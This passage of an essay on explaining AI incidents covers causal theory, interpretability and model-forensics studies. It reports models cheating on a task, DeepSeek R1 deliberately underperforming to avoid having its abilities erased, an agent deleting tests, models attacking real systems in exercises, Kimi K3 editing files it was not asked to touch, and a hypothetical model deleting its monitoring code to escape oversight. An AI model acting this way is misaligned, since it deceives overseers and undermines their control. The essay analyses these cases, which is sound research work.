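On the day, F and E were both 0, so A was 1, C was 0 and G was 1. Changing F to 1 makes A equal 0, but C then becomes 1 and the data are still gone, so the "but for" test wrongly implies that the missing filter was not a cause. If we hold C at 0, its actual value, and change F to 1 again, A and G are both 0, which shows that the missing filter was a cause. Changing E to 1 leaves A and G at 1 whatever else we hold fixed, so the engineer's absence was not a cause.

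To show why a causal test should hold some facts fixed, Halpern uses the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. People who blame Suzy point out that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause.

In the overdetermined case, by contrast, adding one safeguard does not save the data, even with the other held at its actual value, but adding both does. The two absences together are therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. The earlier versions of the definition count each absence as a cause in its own right, because they allow us to suppose that the engineer had been present when we test the filter.

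| How the safeguards work | Does either absence pass the "but for" test? | Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Either one stops the command | Both do | Each absence is a cause |
| They stop it only as a pair | Neither does | The two absences together are the cause |
| The filter stops the agent, the engineer stops the clean-up program | Neither does | Only the missing filter is a cause |

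The answers depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out A and C, the clean-up case has the same equation as the overdetermined one, because in both the data survive only if F and E are 1. The investigator then needs a log that shows which command deleted the data to tell the two cases apart. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. It is useful for incidents because investigators must write down how the safeguards were supposed to interact in order to apply it.

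### Calling one condition "the cause"

If either the filter or the engineer would have been enough to prevent the loss, then the missing filter, the absent engineer and the agent's command were all necessary for it. So were the electricity supply and the company's decision to keep a database. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that nobody has a philosophical right to call just one of them the cause. People still constantly single out one condition, and their choices follow a pattern.

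Hart and Honoré found in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that lawyers and ordinary speakers pick out abnormal conditions and deliberate human acts as causes. Oxygen is a mere condition of most fires, but if a factory takes special care to exclude oxygen and a leak lets it in, the leak would be the cause of the fire that follows. If someone starts a fire on purpose, people trace it back to the arsonist and usually stop there.

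Experiments support the claim about abnormality, and show that breaking a rule can make an act abnormal. In Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser's 2008 study, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Participants mostly agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, found that the effect reverses when either act would have been enough by itself, so that people see an abnormal act as less of a cause.

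Hitchcock and Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), suggest that the habit helps people find a good place to intervene. Telling professors to follow the rule makes more sense than telling assistants to stop doing what they are allowed to do. Germund Hesslow, in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), argues that which cause a speaker picks depends on the comparison they have in mind. The engineer's absence may explain the loss if the comparison is with other days at the same company, while the missing filter may explain it if the comparison is with a firm whose engineer was also away. On this view, which is much like Lipton's account of contrasts, the two answers no longer conflict once both speakers state their comparison.

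*A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) starts from counterfactual explanation but argues that a definition must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact. By this standard, "there was a database" is a useless answer because every customer already knew that. The standard is good for choosing among causes but can't be used to identify them, since a fact may be new to the customers and still have made no difference to the loss.

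Calling one condition "the cause" is legitimate if it was a cause and the speaker makes the comparison or norm clear. "Normal" needs particular care because it can mean usual or proper. If the filter had been off for six months, that was usual, and the engineer's absence was the unusual condition. But if company policy required the filter, leaving it off was still improper, and a company that names only the engineer would be treating its own long-standing breach as background.

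### The funding email

The company in the database case knows its equations because it designed the safeguards. Nobody has equations for why a language model makes a decision, so investigators have to estimate the effects by experiment. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) did this with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wanted to practice model forensics, which means investigating why a model took a particular concerning action.

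Researchers asked Kimi to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The email would go out automatically at 2 p.m. whatever Kimi did. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client was a government security agency, which used the company's product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. Kimi could improve the pitch, refuse, or disclose the surveillance in the email. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which runs contained a disclosure. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2, a model from another Chinese company, never did.

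The researchers then changed parts of the task and ran it again.

| Change to the task | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| No change | 65% |
| Harmless material replaces the surveillance | 0% |
| Ethical content removed (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| No sentence about an automated workflow that people rarely check | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
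| Review states that the operations are legal | 56% |
| Prompt warns that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The 0% result shows that Kimi was responding to the surveillance and did not add warnings to every pitch. Among the narrower changes, removing the ethical content had the largest effect, a drop of 30 points. Singh and colleagues describe this as roughly three times larger than any other, which slightly overstates the difference, because removing the workflow sentence caused a 14-point drop, about half as large. They class that sentence as an enabling factor, meaning that it makes Kimi more likely to act on a concern but does not create the concern. The warning about ruin tested whether Kimi disclosed to protect the company. If it had, the warning should have cut disclosures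 sharply, and it did not.

The researchers also checked whether Kimi behaved as it did because it thought it was being tested. In fewer than 10% of runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. They excluded those runs from the analysis, though the rates in them were nearly the same as in the rest.

These rates describe many runs, but an incident is a single run, so we also need to ask whether the ethical content caused Kimi to disclose in that run. If we paired 100 runs that had the ethical content with 100 that didn't, using the same random draws in each pair, these rates would give 65 disclosures with the content and 35 without. At most 35 of the 65 would have happened anyway, so at least 30 of them, or 46%, needed the ethical content. We can't tell from the rates alone whether a particular disclosure was one of those. The password case is easier because the agent never deleted the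 tests without the password, so every deletion needed it.

### Why the effects do not add up

We can't divide the 65% among its causes, because the reductions from removing each one add up to 70 points. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate by 30 points, the workflow sentence by 14, the risk to investors by 11, the doubt about legality by 9 and the setting in Myanmar by 6.

Joint causes can produce this excess. If a disclosure occurs only when two factors are present together, removing either one prevents it, so testing each factor separately counts the same run twice. The workflow sentence is partly a joint cause, since it made a difference of 14 points when there was surveillance to disclose and none when the review was harmless.

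Overdetermination has the opposite effect. If either of two factors is enough to produce the behavior in a run, changing only one leaves the behavior in place, so that run isn't counted in a test of one factor. When the researchers combined several edits, including those for ethics and law, Kimi still disclosed in 18% of runs. They then varied the country and what they call the misrepresentation cue, a sentence in the legal review about investor materials that described the client's work only as "regional security services".

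| With several other factors already removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the cue alone made no real difference (18% to 19%), and changing the country alone lowered the rate by 5 points. If the effects were additive, making both changes would have lowered the rate to about 14%, but it fell to 3%. An investigator who tested the two factors one at a time would have dismissed the cue and thought the country barely mattered. This resembles the case in which restoring one safeguard never saves the data.

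The pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. If each rate came from 100 runs, the country's 16-point effect without the cue would be too large to put down to chance. But the evidence that the factors mask each other is the 11-point difference between that effect and the 5-point effect with the cue, and chance alone would typically shift this difference by about 7 points. We would need several hundred runs per cell to be confident of the masking.

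The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors that are each present or absent make 1,024 versions of the task, and running each version 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. A practical compromise is to test factors one at a time, then remove the strongest and test the rest again, which is roughly what Singh and colleagues did. This can still miss a pair of factors that substitute for each other if the investigators never remove both.

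The same difficulty affects the explanations automated systems give the public. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who learns that the bank's system refused the loan because of their account balance. The applicant will naturally infer that a higher balance would help. With a complex model, that may no longer be true if the applicant's income or another feature also changes.

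### One edit that changes several things

Investigators edit the words of a prompt, but they usually want to change only one thing the model understands from them. The researchers changed the recipient of the email and kept the surveillance material the same. Kimi disclosed in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for new investors, 56% for a possible buyer of the company, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. They conclude that Kimi was protecting recipients with money at stake, and that the rates would have been more similar if Kimi had had the same ethical objection in every case.

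The numbers are evidence against an objection that doesn't depend on the audience. They support the conclusion about money less strongly, because changing the recipient also changes who has a right to the information. The legal review was an internal document for executives, which directors are entitled to read but landlords are not. A model that responded only to confidentiality might therefore also disclose most often to the board and least often to landlords. A better test would use recipients for whom the two explanations predict different disclosure rates, such as a director with no shares and an outside lender with a great deal of money at risk.

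The edit that removed the ethical content has a similar weakness. Tracking vehicles is less cruel than tracking a persecuted minority, but it is also less likely to be illegal or to embarrass investors, which may explain some of the 30-point drop. To check whether the edit had worked, the researchers made Kimi justify each change to the email. Justifications that mentioned human rights disappeared, and the share that mentioned ethics fell from 84% to 26%. Kimi gave legal and financial reasons more prominence, so those concerns remained, though they may have become weaker.

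In another of their tasks, an edit removed one cause of cheating but added another. Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contained it. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But in its chain of thought, the model more often treated the casual version as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. Removing the pressure of assessment may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the net drop of 20 points.

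Sometimes an edit to a prompt doesn't fully change what it is meant to change. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to erase its abilities. Its chain of thought showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. Adding a sentence that said the user wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability lowered the rate of underperformance from 60.5% to 34.9%, and more thorough rewording lowered it to about 6%. An investigator who tried only the first edit would have wrongly concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour.

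### Checking one method against another

Singh and colleagues recommend using several methods that are likely to fail in different ways. For the funding email, they added five methods. They had Gemini grade Kimi's chain of thought for legal reasoning, required Kimi to justify its edits as it made them, described the situation to Kimi and asked what it would do, questioned it after runs in which it had disclosed, and had it rank five possible motives.

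The results only partly agree. Kimi ranked human rights first, in line with the large effect of the ethical content. But in its justifications, it cited protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every run where it disclosed, more often than it cited ethics. In all 70 runs where the researchers asked why it had wanted to tell investors in particular, Kimi chose protecting them over holding the company to account. That fits the researchers' reading of the recipient test. But the question was about investors and offered no option about human rights, so the answers couldn't show whether protecting investors or human rights mattered more to Kimi overall.

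Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If three methods each mislead one time in five, all three will mislead together once in 125 cases when their errors are independent, but they can do so as often as one time in five when they share a flaw. The five extra methods all rely on text that Kimi wrote, and several also rely on another language model to interpret it. If Kimi tends to give respectable reasons after the fact, all five could be wrong in the same way.

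The edits to the task don't share this weakness because they measure what Kimi did, which is a good reason to give them more weight than Kimi's answers, as the researchers do. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no independent record of the true causes to check their conclusions against, and that their methods work best when one simple factor is decisive. They would be more confident if evidence from inside the model matched the results of the edits.

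## Explaining by what happens inside the model

The edits to Kimi's task showed which parts of the prompt affected the disclosure rate, but not how the model got from the prompt to a decision, which a mechanistic explanation would show. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Explaining the change means showing how each stage leads to the next.

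### Why a mechanism can give more control than a law

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predict how voltage changes when a nerve cell fires. They had fitted the equations to their measurements and did not know how the cell's membrane let sodium and potassium ions through. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver argues that the equations therefore described the nerve impulse without fully explaining it. Biologists later found that the ions pass through proteins that open and close like gates. The equations already implied that a cell with too little sodium current would not fire, but finding the proteins gave drug designers a specific target. Local anaesthetics work by blocking the proteins that let sodium through.

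A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size and data, but an engineer can't use it to work out which weights to change if the model gets one kind of question wrong. People can sometimes control a system without knowing its mechanism, as doctors did when they relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Knowing the mechanism helps most when the usual remedy fails or has side effects, because then somebody has to find a different place to intervene.

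Not every part that affects a behaviour belongs to its mechanism. Stopping a person's heart stops them doing arithmetic, but the heart is not part of how they add. Under Craver's test of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism only if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. In the invented incident, researchers would suppress the suspected pattern of activity and see whether the agent stops deleting tests. They would also check whether the pattern differs between situations where the agent tampers with tests and situations where it doesn't. A part of the network that is equally active whatever the agent does fails Craver's test, even if the agent can do nothing without it.

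Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that a system's behaviour partly consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour first and then watch the parts respond. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered in 2021 by treating such an experiment as a change to the system's input. On this view, components are whatever lies on the causal path from input to output. This suits neural networks, because researchers can change the prompt and record every number the network computes between the prompt and the output.

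### Testing a claim about a network's insides

Those numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Researchers often claim that certain activations represent a property, such as whether two symbols match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for such a claim. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

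They illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of symbols and answers yes if both pairs match or if neither does. So AA CC and AB CD get a yes, and AA CD gets a no. Suppose researchers think a network that has learned this task checks each pair separately and then compares the results. They could test this in three steps.

1. Find a candidate. The researchers record activations for many inputs and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out from them whether the second pair matches. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information, but later layers may not use it.
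2. Intervene. The researchers run the network on AB CD and on AA CC, and it answers yes both times. Then they run AB CD again, but replace the candidate activations with those from the AA CC run and let the network compute the rest as usual. This is called activation patching.
3. Compare the result with the prediction. If the hypothesis is right, the network now treats the second pair as matching and the first as not matching, so it should answer no. Both original runs gave a yes, so a no can't have been copied from either of them.

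The researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. They need to compare this score with the score from patching irrelevant activations. A score of 60% would be weak evidence if matching and non-matching pairs were equally common, because half the patches would then replace a value with the same value, and even patching activations that have no effect would produce the predicted answer half the time.

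The replacement values also matter. Some researchers set activations to zero instead of copying them from another run (resampling), but the network may never produce a zero at that point. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a study in which zeroing and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### When a simple model counts as an explanation

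The theory of causal abstraction generalises this test. It compares the network, L, with a simple causal model, H, which here has one variable for each pair and one for the answer. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model, and τ translates activations into values of the simple model's variables. It must make no difference whether one changes the network, runs it and translates the result, or translates the change first and runs the simple model.

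Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand. One of its units subtracts the fourth input from the third, another subtracts the third from the fourth, and both replace negative results with zero. If the two inputs are equal, both units are 0. If they are 1 and 0, the units are 1 and 0. So τ maps equal units to "the second pair matches", and setting both units to 0 corresponds to making that variable true in the simple model.

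Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work on the same task, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that matched a variable of the simple model. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, so each variable corresponded to a direction in that space, which is a fixed mixture of many neurons' values.

But if we allow any translation, the test becomes too easy. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks the first pair and then computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, without checking the second pair separately. The final answer and the result for the first pair together determine whether the second pair matches, so under a suitable translation this circuit also counts as implementing the simple model. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the translation, every network that solves a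 task implements every algorithm for it.

Geiger and colleagues accept this result, because an experimenter could still use the translation to control the network. But they deny that every such translation is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs. If a child really compares pairs, replacing the faces with arrows shouldn't confuse her, but a translation contrived to fit the old cases gives no reason to expect that she will cope with the change. The same answer seems right for incidents, where people want to know what the agent will do in untried situations.

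*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the definition is also all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to apply to explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues reply that the theory extends to approximate abstractions. An investigator who uses an approximate abstraction should report the proportion of interventions that had the predicted result and describe those that did not.

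### Four conditions and a list of virtues

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation of a neural network. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not the software around it. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong.

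They also want an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer, because an explanation that only reproduces the network's outputs could describe a different method that gives the same answers. Requiring a match at every layer is probably too strict for large models, since it would exclude an experiment that correctly identifies one important step but leaves the others unknown.

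The model-level condition limits how much of an incident these explanations can cover. In the invented case, they could show how a password in the prompt raised the probability of a login command, but not why the password was in the log or why the harness ran the command. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that only whole systems act in the world, and that groups of agents may behave in ways that no study of a single agent would explain.

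Several explanations can satisfy all four conditions, so *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), lists virtues for choosing among them. Many concern how well an explanation fits the evidence. Accuracy is the probability it gives to the observed data, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Co-explanation measures how well it connects separate observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two models a 50% chance of tampering with tests, but implies that either both will tamper or neither will. It then gives a 50% probability to both tampering, compared with 25% for an explanation that gives each model the same chance but treats the two as independent.

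Another virtue, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score, which is the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity. If we measure both in bits, an extra clause that takes 10 bits to write is worth adding only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as probable. This penalises adding an exception to a theory for each run that doesn't fit. But the score depends on how we measure complexity, and they say the right measure is still an open question.

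They find that explanations based on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, do well on falsifiability but rarely connect different behaviours or appeal to general laws. They also discuss compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter proof, but nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

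### Several mechanisms for one network

A case that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention shows why such virtues are needed. Two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model on the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then combine the results.

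They tried two such algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit allowed, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed, for a total of 45,543.

The 85 circuits are less troubling than they seem, because a circuit that can do the job alone may not be the one that does it in the whole network, just as a safeguard that could have stopped a command may not be the one that did. The 159 matches are a more serious problem, because those tests changed activations inside the intact network. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there were few cases in which an explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute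 several functions at once, they found fewer explanations per function, though the number stopped falling after four functions.

No network had exactly one interpretation. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One, a pragmatic reply, is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts and controls the network. This is convincing if the competing explanations agree about every possible intervention, because the choice between them then makes no practical difference. It is less so if they agree only about the interventions someone has tried, since an engineer who uses one of them to repair a model could then get unexpected results. In the paper's experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still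 left more than one. Méloux and colleagues think it might help to check an explanation in several different ways, or to use stricter causal tests, especially tests that require a justification for leaving out the rest of the network. They also allow that the problem may be unavoidable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

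Méloux and colleagues admit that language models differ drastically from their small networks, but later work suggests the problem persists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that perform the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Such circuits need not conflict, since a model may produce the same result in several ways. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits were not interchangeable, and that different defensible choices of analysis led to different evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* studied three families of language models and found alternative circuits more often when the model was unsure of its answer. Incidents may often involve close decisions, such as the invented agent's 30% chance of deleting the tests, and a single published circuit for such a decision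 deserves particular caution.

### CHIVE and the function with misleading names

Even a correct account of a model's activations may add little to what investigators can learn from its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks tested whether it adds anything in *Would this change your answer?*. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what a model would do with a changed input. To find suitable cases, they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four stages:

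1. Sample. A model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Screen. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. Investigate. An agent makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one, it collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
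4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the pipeline keeps the investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

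| Change to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| No change | 87% |
| Rest of the program removed | 93% |
| Comment explains what each input does | 73% |
| Inputs named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |
| Inputs named "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Inputs named "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| Inputs named "a" and "b" | 3% |

The two names together misled Gemma far more than either one alone, and similar names had a weaker effect. CHIVE's report also lists the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to stay helpful as refuted. "Refuted" is too strong, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. The request may have overcome such a reluctance, or it may have made Gemma check the code more carefully. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong, so they scored the tools in their main test only on the measured effects of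 the edits.

### Three tools that read activations

For this test, they turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then did the same with access to one of three tools:

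- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in prose.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

None of the tools helped the predictor. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

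| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with different numbers of tool calls. The tools affected the predictions, but the improvements and mistakes roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

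In one example, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". This is a famous streamer's name, but it was also the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's output at that word mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

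The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Opus, acting as a judge, found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims. We would expect this if reading activations mainly shows what information is present. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention.

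Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions, because changing the prompt would have given the predictor the answer and changing activations would nearly have done so. Their result is therefore not evidence against activation patching. It also doesn't cover tools that analyse weights or circuits, or better versions of the three tools they tested.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a secret or an unusual habit. In those models, the implanted idea could appear in the activations even when nothing in the prompt mentioned it, so it stood out. In CHIVE's cases, the causes were ordinary parts of the prompt, which the predictor could already read.

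Tools might also suggest explanations that nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause, such as badly translated training data that made a model answer an English prompt in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Opus models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to show that tools never suggest anything new, but a surprising readout is more impressive if nobody could have guessed it from the transcript.

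### When an incident needs this level of detail

Behavioural evidence is often enough. The company in the invented incident knows from its reruns that removing the password prevents this kind of deletion in the conditions it tested, and it doesn't need to know which activations were involved. Behavioural tests are also cheap. A CHIVE investigation, for example, costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

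Evidence from inside the model is more useful when the behaviour is too rare to reproduce. If an agent deletes tests in one run in 10,000, seeing 30 deletions takes about 300,000 runs. But anyone with the weights can feed the saved transcript back through the model and recover nearly the same activations that preceded the deletion. They can then patch those activations and measure how the probability of the deletion command changes, without waiting for another deletion.

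Internal evidence is also useful when every available edit changes several things at once. Suppose investigators suspect that an agent acted as it did because it mistook a real server for a test, although it never wrote this down. Telling the agent that the server is real might correct that assumption, but it might also make the agent more careful in general. The investigators could instead leave the prompt alone and suppress activations that seem to represent being in a test. Those activations may also affect caution, so the investigators should check how suppressing them affects unrelated tasks.

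People most want tools for reading activations when they ask about a model's unstated assumptions, but these questions usually have no known answer to check the tools against. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used such tools for these questions in its published assessments of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, mostly with warnings about how far to trust them. Karvonen and colleagues think that because the tools fail on easier questions, they are likely to do badly on harder ones. These failures are a reason to treat a readout as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it.

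Outsiders with the prompt and paid access to a model can rerun it to check its behaviour, but they can't patch its activations without the weights, which many companies keep secret. A company that bases its explanation on internal evidence would need to let an independent investigator repeat the interventions and test other possible mechanisms. Otherwise its customers have no way to tell whether the mechanism it found was the only one that fitted the evidence.

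## Explaining by motive and belief

People usually explain one another's actions by giving reasons rather than by describing brain activity. For example, a man crosses the road because he wants coffee and believes that the café opposite is open. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson analysed such a reason as a pair of attitudes, a desire for something and a belief that the action will help to get it. Developers often explain AI incidents in the same way. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim about the models' beliefs as too firm.

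### Reasons that fit and reasons that cause

William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain actions without general laws. To explain why a commander retreated, a historian works out what the commander wanted and what he believed about the two armies, then shows that retreating was sensible. Dray called this rational explanation. Hempel objected that it shows only that a retreat was appropriate. Commanders don't always do what is appropriate, so Hempel thought the historian must add that this one was acting rationally, and must also rely on a general law that people who act rationally usually do what their situation calls for.

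Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. A manager may have a good reason to dismiss an employee, such as cutting costs, but dismiss him out of spite, in which case the need to cut costs doesn't explain the dismissal. Davidson later admitted that causing the action isn't enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason.

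Suppose an agent deletes tests, and someone claims that it wanted a clean test report and believed deletion was an acceptable way to get one. On Dray's account, this claim explains the deletion by showing that it made sense. On Davidson's account, the explanation must also show that the belief contributed to the deletion. An investigator can test this by correcting the belief and rerunning the agent. If the agent deletes the tests just as often, the belief probably wasn't its reason, even if its chain of thought often mentions the belief.

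### Giving a model a motive

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is one way to attribute motives to a machine without settling what goes on inside it. People who play against a chess computer expect it to protect its queen because they treat it as a rational player that wants to win. For Dennett, a system that people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics, takes a similar view and defines motives as simple factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. Calling a model lazy then means roughly that it takes shortcuts in many kinds of task, and more often when the work is long, but doesn't imply that it feels reluctant.

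The post also includes an objection, credited mainly to Jack Lindsey. A model may be "split-brained", with a belief at one token but not at another, or with one circuit that drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. The network also produces the text of a character, the assistant, and may influence that text in ways that don't reflect the character's outlook. If a model blackmails somebody in one test, that may not show that the assistant is unethical in general.

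On Dennett's approach, a model has a motive only if some simple factor predicts what it does across contexts, and researchers can test for that. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran such tests on unsanctioned behaviour by varying 12 features of the environment independently and estimating the effect of each. But the approach doesn't settle what a model knew when it acted. If the activations represent a fact at one token and not at the next, that question may have no single answer.

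*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a formal test of intention with the same limitation. The test measures how much power an agent had over an outcome and how close its choices came to the best ones for causing it. Suppose a vehicle could have made a collision anywhere from 5% to 85% likely, and its choices made it 77% likely. That is 90% of the way from the lowest probability to the highest, which is evidence that the vehicle acted intentionally. If the result is less clear, the method generates variations of the scenario and averages over them. The test could show that an agent was trying to break into a certain server, but an agent that believed the server was a replica would score as high as one that knew it was real.

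### Misalignment and mistake

That difference affects what a developer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make a program run faster, a filter that asks for approval before destructive commands should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter.

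The post therefore classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes what looks like a mistake. A user asked Kimi K3 why a program had carried on silently instead of reporting a failure. Kimi took the question as an instruction and edited three files.

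The definitions omit cases between knowing and not realising. Criminal law covers these with recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. For example, a model that assigns a 10% probability to its target being real, and attacks it anyway, doesn't know that it is doing harm but has noticed that it might be.

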